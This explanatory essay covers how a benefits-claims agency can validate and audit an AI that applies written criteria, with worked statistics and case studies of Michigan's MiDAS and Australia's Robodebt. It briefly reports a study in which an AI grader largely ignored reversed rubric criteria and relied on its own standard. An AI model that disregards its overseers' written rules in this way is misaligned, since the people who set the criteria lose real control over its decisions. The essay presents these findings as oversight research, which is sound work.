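A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, 0.53 is "moderate". In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an AI grader and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 judgements, with a kappa of 0.76, which is "substantial". That rate was only about four points higher than the claims readers', but the kappa was much higher because the agreement expected by chance was only about 55%.

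The agency's readers have most of their trouble with refusals. Reader B would have approved 15 of the 40 claims that reader A refused. The criteria seem to identify most of the claims that should be approved, but they don't settle which ones should be refused.

This limits what the agency can expect from its AI. A model that copied reader A perfectly would still disagree with reader B on 30 claims. A model that approved all claims without reading them would have a kappa of zero, but its vendor could truthfully advertise that it agrees with human experts 80% of the time.

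Kappa is also imprecise with 200 claims. The true value probably lies between about 0.38 and 0.69, so a rise to 0.60 on the next batch could easily be due to chance.

### What to do about the disagreements

A low kappa could mean that the criteria are vague or that the readers were careless, and the agency has to look at the 30 disputed claims to find out. Evaluation teams often average the scores or take a majority vote instead. Tallam objects in the Hindustan Times that this throws away the most important information, and recommends responding to each disagreement according to its cause. At the agency, the causes might break down as follows:

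| Cause | Claims | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One reader missed a document | 8 | Correct the decision |
| The readers understood a phrase differently | 13 | Reword the criterion and recheck earlier decisions |
| The file lacked a necessary fact | 5 | Ask the claimant for it |
| The readers disagreed about what the policy should be | 4 | Have the criteria-setter decide |

Only the 13 claims in the second row are evidence of unclear wording. Small misunderstandings can cause such disagreements. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), people labelled changes in an AI's answers. Some readers took "no regression" to mean that an answer had not got worse, when it was supposed to mean that the original answer was already right. The researchers renamed the label "already correct" and wrote three rules for settling the remaining disputes.

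*SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test of how well language models clarify scientific problems, used a stricter method. An expert first scored five practice cases for which the researchers had already agreed on the expected scores. Wherever the expert's scores differed, the researchers changed the wording of the criteria and kept their expected scores. This is sensible if the expected scores are right. But because of criteria drift, a reader who disagrees with an expected score may have noticed something the researchers missed, so the agency should be willing to change either the wording or the score. The same expert then produced all the reference scores for 80 cases, and the researchers point out that these can't show how far experts agree.

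It helps to identify what is wrong with the criteria before revising them. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) uses a language model to revise criteria in light of experts' comments, and has it distinguish between criteria that are too broad, missing, redundant or unclear about when they apply. If a claim was refused because the criteria didn't mention carers, they need a new sentence. If it was refused because "serious illness" excluded depression, that term needs a better definition. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) keeps or strengthens each existing criterion and adds new ones only where the experts' comments reveal a gap. This is useful because criteria otherwise tend to get longer with every meeting.

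### Why people shouldn't approve the AI's answers

The two readers' final decisions become the reference answers against which the agency measures the AI. Showing readers the AI's decisions and asking them to correct any mistakes would be easier, but it would understate the AI's error rate. If the AI decides 20 of the 200 claims wrongly and readers catch 30% of the mistakes, the agency's usual rate, they will correct six and approve fourteen. The AI will then appear to have an error rate of 3% instead of 10%.

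In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured this effect with 410 online workers. The workers read excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston and labelled them with the themes that applied, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw labels suggested by an AI, while others worked without help.

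OpenAI's GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 when its labels were compared with the New York labels of people who had worked alone. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 when compared with the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

The suggestions also changed what the conversations appeared to be about. People working alone found that 4 of the 200 New York excerpts were about basing vaccine decisions on data, but people who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. The suggestions didn't save time either, though people may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

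Showing readers the AI's decisions first would also distort the agreement figures. When the software highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, all five workers accepted 38% of them, compared with 8% without the highlighting. Two claims readers who both saw the AI's decision could therefore reach a high kappa even if the criterion was still as vague as before.

Schroeder and colleagues used a subjective task and workers with no special knowledge of it, so experienced claims staff would probably follow the AI less than those workers did. But hiding the AI's decision from the staff takes almost no effort.

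### Using other AI models to find vague wording

If two people disagree about a vague criterion, several AI models might disagree about it too. The agency could then find its bad wording without paying anybody to read claims. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this idea with five models from three companies. The models graded news summaries, medical conversations and chat dialogues that people had already rated. One of the five, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the criteria they disagreed about most. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way.

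On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria made the models agree more with one another. Their agreement rose by 0.069 from 0.577 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two graders. Rewriting the other criteria had a much smaller effect. But the models' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim set in advance.

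The models probably came to interpret the criteria the same way without getting any closer to the experts' interpretation. At the agency, five models might all agree after a rewrite that "close family" excludes grandparents. Their earlier disagreement would have helped show that the phrase needed attention, but someone with authority still has to decide whether the death of a grandparent counts.

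Han and Kim also cite research by Huynh and colleagues, which found that adding representative examples and context tended to bring AI graders' judgments closer to people's, while making the criteria more complicated had the opposite effect. So the agency's table of decided cases is probably worth keeping, but a fifth clause about hospital stays may not be.

### Whether rewording changes the decisions

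Before the agency adopts new wording, it should find out which decisions the wording would change. It can run the AI on 1,000 past claims three times, twice with the old criteria and once with the new. The old criteria need two runs because a model can decide the same claim differently from one run to the next. Han and Kim found that one small model scored items almost identically each time, while another changed its scores much more often.

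Suppose the two runs with the old criteria differ on 10 claims, and the new criteria change the answer on 50. About 10 of those 50 changes might have happened anyway, so the rewording has a real but modest effect. To find out whether the new wording is better, two people decide the 50 claims without knowing which version gave which answer. If the new wording is right on 34 and the old on 16, the agency has 18 fewer errors per 1,000 claims. If the versions were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. Nobody has to read the other 950 claims for this comparison, because both versions gave the same answer on them.

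The agency should also check which way the decisions changed. If 45 of the 50 go from payment to refusal, the criteria-setter has made the agency less generous, even if the edit was meant to clarify the criterion.

A different test checks whether the AI is following the criteria at all. The agency can shorten the deadline from 60 days to 30 in a test copy. Every claim that arrived between days 31 and 60 without an excuse should change from on time to late. If many of them don't, the model is relying on something other than the text, perhaps its own standard for a reasonable deadline. The agency can also make a change that doesn't affect the meaning, such as replacing "received" with "got", and check that the decisions stay the same.

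Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran the same kind of test on an AI that graded answers to medical questions. They reversed the meaning of a criterion without changing the answer, so a grader that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdict every time. The AI did so in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. When they instead kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that didn't, the AI changed its verdict in 37.7% of pairs.

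Bagaria and colleagues say this is not a limitation of model capacity, but they tested only one grader, the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites even though people checked them. A current large model would probably do much better. The result is still a good reason to run the test on whichever model the agency uses, because people who set the criteria have no real control over the system if their edits don't affect its decisions.

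### Bainbridge and the loss of skill

All this testing depends on people who can decide a claim well without the AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the skill its supervisors need. Her main examples were industrial plants where designers automated whatever they could and left an operator to watch the process and take over if it failed. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because failures tend to be unusual, but the operator now gets less practice. The first generation of supervisors may manage because they used to run the plant by hand, but their successors have only watched it.

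The agency's criteria-setters are like that first generation. They have read thousands of files, so they know that claimants often mention the real reason for a delay over the phone. Someone who takes the job in ten years may have read none, and might delete the instruction to check the call log because it seems unnecessary.

Some experimental evidence supports part of this argument. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers who were learning to use a new programming library. Using AI left them worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults, and on average didn't make them significantly faster. These experiments concern people who never acquired a skill, so they don't show whether, or how quickly, experts lose one they already have.

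### What developers report at Microsoft

The survey of code review by Newman and colleagues suggests how the next generation of experts might learn less from reviewing code. The company surveyed is evidently Microsoft, where three of the four authors work, and they also interviewed 24 developers there. Among the 322 respondents of whom 71% reported a shift towards higher-level concerns, 62% said reviewing felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, while 19% disagreed. Half found it less valuable for learning new ways to write code. One interviewee complained of being "just a pass through back to these LLMs".

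But developers were split on whether reviewing had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the code, with 43% saying it had and 38% disagreeing. Experienced reviewers may therefore still be learning from reviews while passing on less to their colleagues.

These are self-reports based on developers' memories of work before AI, and nobody tested their skills. Only 8% of respondents had started reviewing after AI-assisted coding arrived, so the survey's evidence is weakest for the people who matter most to Bainbridge's argument.

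Some of these developers already revise criteria against cases. A quarter of the 1,203 who answered a question about strategies had used feedback from human reviews to improve an AI reviewer's instructions, or had seen colleagues do it. This feedback depends on developers still reading code.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a direct test of whether people understand the AI-assisted work they are responsible for. The test is meant for companies that develop the most advanced AI and increasingly use AI to do the research. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and studies it in advance. The people responsible then have to explain it in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. They get little notice and may use AI to find and display their work, but not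 to answer questions.

At least one of the company's people must be able to explain each important part of the work, though no one person has to know everything. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, because often nobody in the field can. The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until its people have filled the gap in their understanding. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions. To keep individuals from becoming scapegoats, a failure must not affect anyone's performance review.

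Auditors wouldn't need to examine everything to detect a widespread problem. If a share *f* of the work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

Bodkin and colleagues support the proposal with data from public AI projects at 224 organisations on GitHub. They compared early 2024, before AI agents wrote much code, with late 2025 and the first half of 2026. Someone other than the author still reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use, but reviewers wrote fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. For changes with signs of AI use, the comment rate fell to 36% of the early 2024 level.

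They read this as a sign of reduced attention, which would fit the decline in human review that He and colleagues found at one company. However, the median increase in code submitted by regular contributors was 183%, so reviewers may have written roughly as many comments as before and spread them over almost three times as much code. AI tools may also have removed small faults that reviewers used to comment on. A reviewer who writes nothing might still understand a change, so we can't tell from the data how much understanding the projects have lost.

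No organisation has tried the audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading standards as immature. A claims agency could run a simpler version. An auditor would bring twenty claims that the AI has decided and ask the criteria-setter to predict each decision and point to the sentence in the criteria that led to it. A criteria-setter who gets eight wrong doesn't understand how the criteria affect the AI's decisions.

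### Keeping criteria-setters in contact with cases

The agency could rotate staff so that each criteria-setter spends one month a year deciding complicated claims while an experienced case reviewer takes over the criteria. This keeps the criteria-setter in practice and trains a possible successor. But more people then edit the criteria, and a newcomer may undo an exception that a colleague carefully made. A period of overlap would reduce that risk. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when the expert on an important AI system leaves, the remaining people should have two months to show that they understand the system if they want to keep changing it.

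Rotation leaves long gaps, so criteria-setters should also read claims every week. Reading twenty claims a week, at fifteen minutes each, would take five hours and add up to about 1,000 claims a year. Most should be chosen at random, because someone who sees only complaints and difficult cases will forget what ordinary claims look like. The criteria-setter should decide each claim before seeing the AI's answer. The same readings can also help estimate the AI's error rate.

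The work has to be tolerable, or people will stop paying attention. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 exam answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred looking for the AI's particular weaknesses or making sure that borderline answers got fair marks. They also wanted to contribute something meaningful and discuss the work with other people. Two criteria-setters at the agency could therefore read some of the same claims each week and discuss any they disagree on. If their kappa starts falling, their interpretations are diverging.

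**Dated revisions.** The agency would do better to collect proposed changes to its criteria, test them together and adopt them on a fixed date each quarter, with an exception for serious faults. People who read claims every week will keep finding things to change. If the agency edited the criteria each time, two people who filed on the same day could face different rules, and the latest test results would apply to wording no longer in use. Each version should have a date and a note of the claims that prompted it, so that a later criteria-setter can find out why the 30 days start on the date of death. The agency should also run each new version on the previous quarter's refusals. If 60 of those claims would have been paid under the new version, the criteria-setter has to decide whether to reopen them.

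## Finding errors when nobody reads each case

The claims agency tested its criteria before it adopted them, but the AI will still make errors on the 90,000 routine claims a year that no person reads. A blurred receipt, a fault in how the AI reads one hospital's letters and a mistake in the criteria can all lead to wrongful refusals. The agency needs a different check to find each of these problems.

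### Three kinds of error

In a **scattered error**, the criterion is sound but the AI misapplies it more or less at random. For example, it misreads the date on a blurred receipt and refuses one claim.

In a **concentrated error**, the criterion is also sound, but the AI keeps misapplying it to one kind of case. For example, one hospital might print the discharge date in small type at the foot of its letters, where the AI overlooks it. The AI then makes the same mistake on late claims that depend on those letters.

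With a **wrong criterion**, the AI follows the agency's instructions but still makes the wrong decision. Suppose the legislation gives claimants 30 days from when they learn of a death, but the agency's criteria count from the date of death. A man learns of his estranged brother's death six weeks late and files the next day. The agency refuses his claim, as its criteria require, even though he filed within the legal time limit.

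Vague wording can make these distinctions hard to draw. If the criteria say "serious illness" and the AI leaves out depression, people could reasonably blame either the AI or the wording. A practical test is whether a careful person applying the written criteria would have decided the claim differently. If that person would have reached the same decision, the agency has to change the criteria.

### Which check finds which error

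The agency can have people read cases before decisions take effect. It can run a blind sample audit, in which people decide a random sample of claims afresh without seeing the AI's answers. It can also study appeals and monitor outcomes after the decisions, such as how refusal rates differ between hospitals or how many refused claimants later prove they were entitled to the money.

| Check | Scattered errors | Concentrated errors | Wrong criterion |
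|---|---|---|---|
| Case reading | Corrects some of them, one at a time | Corrects some, but readers may not notice the pattern | Only if readers look beyond the criteria and someone listens to them |
| Blind sample audit | Estimates how many there are | Good for common faults, poor for rare ones | Not if the auditors apply the same criteria |
| Appeals | Only errors that hurt someone who then appeals | The same, though similar appeals can reveal a pattern | Yes, if the appeal body can reject the criterion |
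| Outcome monitoring | Rarely | Yes, if the agency compares the right groups | Sometimes, if the outcome doesn't depend on the criterion |

Reviewers can miss a concentrated error even when they read every case. If the hospital fault affects 300 claims a year and six reviewers divide all the claims between them, each sees about one affected claim a week. A reviewer who corrects it has no particular reason to think that the other five are correcting the same error. A chart of refusal rates by hospital could reveal the fault without anyone reading a claim, although someone would then have to read several to find the cause.

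Outcome monitoring works best where the correct answer later becomes known, as it does with interval cancers in breast screening. But the agency's figures don't distinguish a wrongly refused claimant who gives up from one who was never entitled.

### Why checking against the criteria cannot expose a wrong criterion

An auditor who checks decisions against the criteria is checking whether the AI followed them. If a criterion conflicts with the law, the AI can follow it every time and give answers that are legally wrong, and the audit will record no errors. A larger sample doesn't help. The agency could audit all 100,000 claims this way and still miss the error in its rule on deaths.

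Audit results can even improve as decisions get worse. If the AI mistakenly pays the man whose brother died, the auditors record an error, although he was entitled to the money. A more accurate AI would make fewer of these payments, so the agency's audit results would improve while more people who should be paid were refused.

The agency could check the criteria sentence by sentence. A lawyer who had no part in drafting them would compare each sentence with the legislation and read five decided claims for it, which comes to 200 claims for 40 sentences. This makes more sense than giving auditors the legislation and a random sample of claimants' files, but not the criteria, and asking what each claimant is entitled to. If the rule on deaths wrongly affects 200 claims a year, a sample of 150 would probably contain none of them.

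Some wrong criteria are lawful. Parliament may leave the deadline to the agency, and the agency may choose one that shuts out many of the people it is supposed to help. A lawyer wouldn't object to that, so the agency is more likely to learn of the problem from claimants' organisations or by contacting some of the people it refused.

### What a random sample can show

To estimate the number of scattered errors, the agency can audit 1,500 of the year's 100,000 AI decisions. If the AI is wrong on 2%, the sample will contain about 30 errors. The standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,500), or about 0.36 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.3% to 2.7%. The agency can therefore estimate that the AI makes roughly 1,300 to 2,700 errors a year.

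If the auditors find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 0.2%. This figure comes from the rule of three, an approximation that divides 3 by the sample size to get an upper limit with 95% confidence. There could still be up to 200 errors a year.

If two people each spent fifteen minutes on every claim in the audit, they would need 750 hours in total, compared with 10,000 hours for reading all the claims. Their own mistakes could outnumber the AI's, so a third person has to settle the disagreements before anyone calculates an error rate.

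The ICO expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. If the agency sets its tolerance after the audit, it will be tempted to choose a rate it has just met. The tolerance also affects the sample size. Finding 30 errors in 1,500 claims isn't enough to be confident that the rate is below 2.5%, because the interval extends to 2.7%. The agency would need a sample of about 3,000 claims with the same error rate.

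A sample is less reliable for finding a particular fault. Each claim has a 1.5% chance of being in the sample, so if a fault affects *k* claims, the probability that the sample includes none of them is about 0.985ᵏ.

| Claims affected by the fault | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 50 | 0.75 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 86% |

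Even when the sample includes an affected claim, someone has to recognise the pattern, and a single refusal caused by an overlooked discharge date will look like a scattered error. The auditors have about a 94% chance of seeing at least two claims from the fault that affects 300, but only about a 17% chance with the fault that affects 50. They should therefore try to explain every error they find and then search for others like it. Once they know about the small type, the software can list every refusal that involved a letter from that hospital.

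Sampling is also slow. Suppose the hospital fault affects 25 claims a month and the agency audits 125. The chance that an audit has included an affected claim is about 31% after one month, 68% after three and 90% after six. By then the AI would have wrongly refused 150 people. Monitoring refusal rates by hospital might reveal the fault in weeks.

### Stratified sampling

In a stratified sample, the agency divides its claims into groups and samples each separately, which can make the overall estimate more precise. Of the AI's 2,000 errors, 450 are among the 90,000 routine claims and 1,550 among the 10,000 complicated ones. A simple random sample of 1,500 would include only about 150 complicated claims. If the agency instead samples 550 complicated claims and 950 routine ones, the margin of error falls from 0.7 percentage points to 0.5. A simple random sample would need almost 3,000 claims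 for the same margin.

Stratification helps even more with faults in small groups. Suppose carers make 2,000 of the claims and the AI mishandles 50 of them. A simple sample of 1,500 would contain about 30 carers' claims and miss the fault 47% of the time. If the agency takes 300 of the 1,500 from carers, the chance of missing it falls to about 0.85⁵⁰, or 0.03%. The auditors should see seven or eight affected claims, which is enough to notice a pattern. The overall margin of error rises from 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points, because only 1,200 audited claims represent the remaining 98,000.

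The agency has to weight the results by each group's share of all claims. Suppose the auditors find 15 errors among the 300 carers' claims (5%) and 24 among the other 1,200 (2%). Carers make only 2% of all claims, so the correct estimate of the overall error rate is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 2%, or about 2.1%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 39 errors in 1,500 claims, or 2.6%, which is too high because carers' claims are 20% of the sample.

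The main drawback is that somebody has to choose the groups. An agency might think to group carers together, but it probably wouldn't think to divide claims by where a hospital prints its dates. It can at least group claims by what its software already records, such as the hospital, the language of the documents and whether the AI paid or refused the claim, and it can change the groups each quarter.

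### The elusion test

Lawyers have long estimated errors in material that nobody reads. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over those relevant to the case. In technology-assisted review, people label documents as relevant or not, and software learns from the labels which documents to show them next. They stop when few relevant documents are turning up. Nobody reads the rest, called the discard pile.

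In an elusion test, people read a random sample of the discard pile to estimate how many relevant documents it contains. Suppose the review has found 18,000 relevant documents and discarded 500,000. People read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find that 6 are relevant. That is 0.4%, so the review missed about 2,000 relevant documents. Its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found, is

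18,000 ÷ (18,000 + 2,000) = 90%

Six is a small number to rely on, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 700 to 4,400 missed documents. That puts recall between 80% and 96%.

One reason for testing only the discard pile is that relevant documents can be very rare. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR validation* explains that estimating recall directly then requires a large random sample. If one document in a thousand is relevant, 1,500 documents drawn from the whole collection will contain only one or two relevant ones.

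But the calculation assumes that people correctly labelled every document they read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* uses an invented collection of 5 million documents to show how much labelling errors can matter. Its example takes samples from the documents that reviewers labelled relevant, those they labelled irrelevant and those nobody read.

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
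|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and labelled relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and labelled irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the last sample, so it puts recall at 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. People had read and rejected most of the missing documents.

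Few reviewers are so bad that 40% of what they discard should have been kept. The article's author, Douglas Forrest, has also advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests of what the other side hands over. But researchers have found large gaps between the two tests' results on real documents too. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) tested the methods on 169,000 documents from a real case. In the five results that *The Elusion Illusion* lists, the elusion method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. The largest gap was between 91% with the elusion method and 55% with the fuller test.

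There is less evidence on language models. *The Elusion Illusion* quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, which compared a language-model tool with an older system that learns from reviewers' labels. Recall for the older system and its reviewers was 100% according to an elusion test, but 64% when an expert then judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the review had classified each document. Contract reviewers had wrongly labelled the missing documents irrelevant. The article gives no recall figure for the language model.

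If a language model classifies every document itself, all of its rejections go into the discard pile, so an elusion test can cover them. The count of documents found still needs checking, because it will include some that aren't relevant.

Some courts now ask for sampling from the whole collection. In litigation over insulin prices, a US magistrate judge required it and rejected a defendant's proposal to rely on an elusion sample. She said she was reluctant to impose a method on the party doing the search, but thought the proposed one could produce unreliable recall figures.

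The claims agency could make the same mistake by auditing only the claims that nobody reads. If its reviewers read only the 10,000 complicated claims, at their measured rates 1,049 errors would remain in those claims and 450 in the routine ones. An audit of the unread claims would find an error rate of 0.5% but miss the 1,049 errors in claims that a person had read, which are about 70% of all the remaining errors.

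### What appeals leave out

The agency doesn't have to search for appeals, and they come with an account of what went wrong. But they reveal only a small and unrepresentative share of its errors. Suppose that 1,200 of the 2,000 errors are wrongful refusals and 800 are payments to people who weren't entitled to them. If 10% of the people wrongly refused appeal, and 75% of those appeals succeed, the agency learns about 90 wrongful refusals, or 4.5% of all its errors.

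It learns about none of the 800 wrongful payments, because people rarely appeal against a decision in their favour. If it revised its criteria only in response to appeals, it would gradually make them more generous, whether or not they had been too strict. The Veterans Affairs contract tool had the opposite problem, because the corrections to its prompt dealt only with contracts it had failed to flag.

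People might skip an appeal because they don't understand the letter, think the agency must be right, or decide that $200 isn't worth the trouble. A fall in appeals could mean that the AI has improved or that the letters have become harder to understand.

Successful appeals are still useful if the agency records why each one succeeded. The agency learns little from looking at ninety corrections separately, but if it sees that twelve of them involve the same hospital, it has found a concentrated error.

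### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which accused people of benefit fraud, failed in more than one way. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers roughly 50,000 cases decided between October 2013 and August 2015. The computer decided more than 20,000 of them alone, and staff had some involvement in about 28,000.

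Associated Press (2017) reports that the well-known 93% error rate came from a review, made public in December 2016, of determinations made by the computer system. The rate therefore can't be applied to all 53,633 fraud cases that MiDAS flagged, a total given in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

Many of these findings seem to have been concentrated errors. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a major fault in how the system imported data. As a result, the system often accused people based on incomplete information.

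These cases lacked a check against the evidence. At an error rate of 93%, about nine of ten randomly chosen findings would have been wrong. One person with access to the files could have discovered the problem within days of the launch, but the automated findings continued for 22 months.

The cases with staff involvement had a different problem. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, it had spread a person's wages evenly over a quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks for which they claimed benefits. Someone who worked only in January and claimed in March would appear to have earned wages in both months. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

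That was a wrong criterion, and it accounted for nearly 5,000 of the reversals. Staff were involved but did not prevent the error. An audit that compared the findings with the agency's practice would also have missed it, because the agency's practice was to average wages. Someone needed to ask whether quarterly wages could prove what a person had earned in a particular week.

Some of the people in those 5,000 cases may have committed fraud. The agency reversed such a finding unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't. A reversal therefore shows that the agency couldn't prove fraud, not that there was none.

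Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency contacted claimants and got information it didn't have before. A blind audit that uses only the original file can't find these errors, because the auditor lacks the same facts the computer lacked. The claims agency should therefore have its auditors phone some claimants.

Appeals gave an early warning of the errors. According to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), a February 2016 review by the state auditor found an error rate of 92%, with fraud upheld in only 8% of appeals. The later review of automated findings produced almost the same figure, so people who never appealed were probably wrongly accused about as often as those who did, even though innocent people have more reason to appeal.

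The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations against them, so they couldn't appeal in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes a year of the station's reports on innocent people whom the agency had fined tens of thousands of dollars. It took this reporting, the state's auditors and the agency's re-examination of old cases to expose the scale of the errors. The 93% figure became public sixteen months after the agency had stopped making automated findings.

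### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Its central criterion was income averaging. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

Averaging works well enough for someone with a steady wage. But suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other half. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. She correctly reported no income while on benefits, but averaging makes it look as if she hid $1,000 in each of those fortnights. An auditor who repeated the calculation would find no mistake in it.

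The law based benefits on actual fortnightly income and allowed averaging only in limited circumstances. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records several occasions when a check produced a warning. The Department of Social Services, in the second row below, was responsible for welfare policy and legislation.

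| Date | Check | Result | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Comparison with manual calculations | Just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the manual figure | Continued to develop the scheme |
| 2014 | Legal advice in the Department of Social Services | Averaged debts might not be consistent with the law | Removed references to averaging from the proposal |
| May–June 2015 | Pilot with 2,600 people | About 60% did not respond | Did not send the head of the department the written briefing |
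| 2016–2017 | Concerns from Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer | The process couldn't gather the facts needed to calculate a debt | Did not engage with her concerns |
| March 2017 | Tribunal ruling on an appeal | Averaging was not enough evidence of a debt | Did not appeal, and kept using averaging |

The 2014 comparison was the right kind of test. It could expose a wrong criterion because it checked averaged debts against figures that people had worked out another way. It doesn't show how large the differences were or how many people owed nothing, but a mismatch in 95% of debts should have been enough to stop the scheme until someone found out both.

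The response rate in the pilot was far below what officials had assumed when they budgeted for the scheme. So if the department treats silence as agreement, any false debts the formula produces will go unchallenged in most cases.

Outcome figures did little to help find errors because they depended on the criterion. The department reported that about 80% of the initial letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. It had used averaging to calculate some of those debts, so the 80% could include false debts. Neither that figure nor the remaining 20%, which critics took to be errors, could therefore measure the error rate.

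In early 2017 the minister responsible, Alan Tudge, reduced the automation by requiring a manual step before the department calculated a debt from averaged income, but the department continued to use averaging. As in Michigan, bringing people back into the process did not correct a wrong criterion that they had no power to change.

Appeals worked better than any other outside check, in that the tribunal identified the fault less than two years after the scheme began. But the ruling applied to one person, and Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the department's appeals branch, had not read it. She says in The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) that her 400-person branch could not read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year. That is a fair point, but the department did not have to read every decision to find the ones in which the tribunal called the central criterion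 of a national scheme unlawful. It had even prepared summaries of the relevant cases.

The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the public didn't hear about these rulings because the department accepted each loss instead of appealing to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. It could then cancel one person's debt and keep using averaging for everyone else. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the commission concluded that letting people challenge their own debts "could make no impression" on a failure of this scale.

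From the start, the scheme lacked an independent legal review of the criterion by someone with the power to stop it. By January 2017, the Department of Human Services had still not obtained its own legal advice on whether this use of averaging was lawful. In 2019, two women, Ms Masterton and Deanna Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court, which led the government to seek the Solicitor-General's opinion. In November it stopped basing debts on averaging alone, after using averaging for more than four years. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

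The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the department's successor, Services Australia, set up a system to identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal and policy issues and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also wanted the tribunal's replacement to publish important first-tier rulings on social security.

The claims agency could adopt a stricter version. Any successful appeal that rejects a criterion, rather than the AI's use of it, would go to the criteria-setter and a lawyer within a week. While they considered it, the AI would send claims that depend on that criterion to a case reviewer. The criteria-setter and lawyer would also have to estimate how many earlier decisions were affected. Documents published by Right to Know show that, in a separate matter involving a different method of dividing up people's income, Australia's Ombudsman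 asked Services Australia to plan a statistically significant sample of past cases. The sample was to cover underpayments as well as debts, so it could reveal errors that people did not know to appeal.

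## Keeping records that an outsider can check

The sample of past cases that Australia's Ombudsman requested is useful only if the agency kept enough information about each case for someone else to check it. Suppose an auditor asks the claims agency two years from now why it refused a particular claim.

### What an auditor can reconstruct

If a case reviewer refused the claim, the auditor will find the file, a signature and perhaps a note such as "late, no good reason". The file contains everything the reviewer could have read, but it doesn't show which pages they opened or what they took "good reason" to mean. The auditor can at least ask them, but each of the agency's six reviewers will have read more than 30,000 other claims by then, so the answer will be mostly guesswork.

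If an AI refused the claim under written criteria, the auditor can read the criteria and object to them without opening any files. They can also run the claim again with one detail changed. If the AI accepts the claim after someone retypes the discharge date in larger print, the auditor has probably found the cause of the refusal. A human reviewer given the altered claim might well remember the original.

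Removal may leave only the output or, as at the Dutch benefit and tax agencies, rules that nobody can extract from the software.

| Auditor's question | Case reviewer | AI with criteria-setters | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
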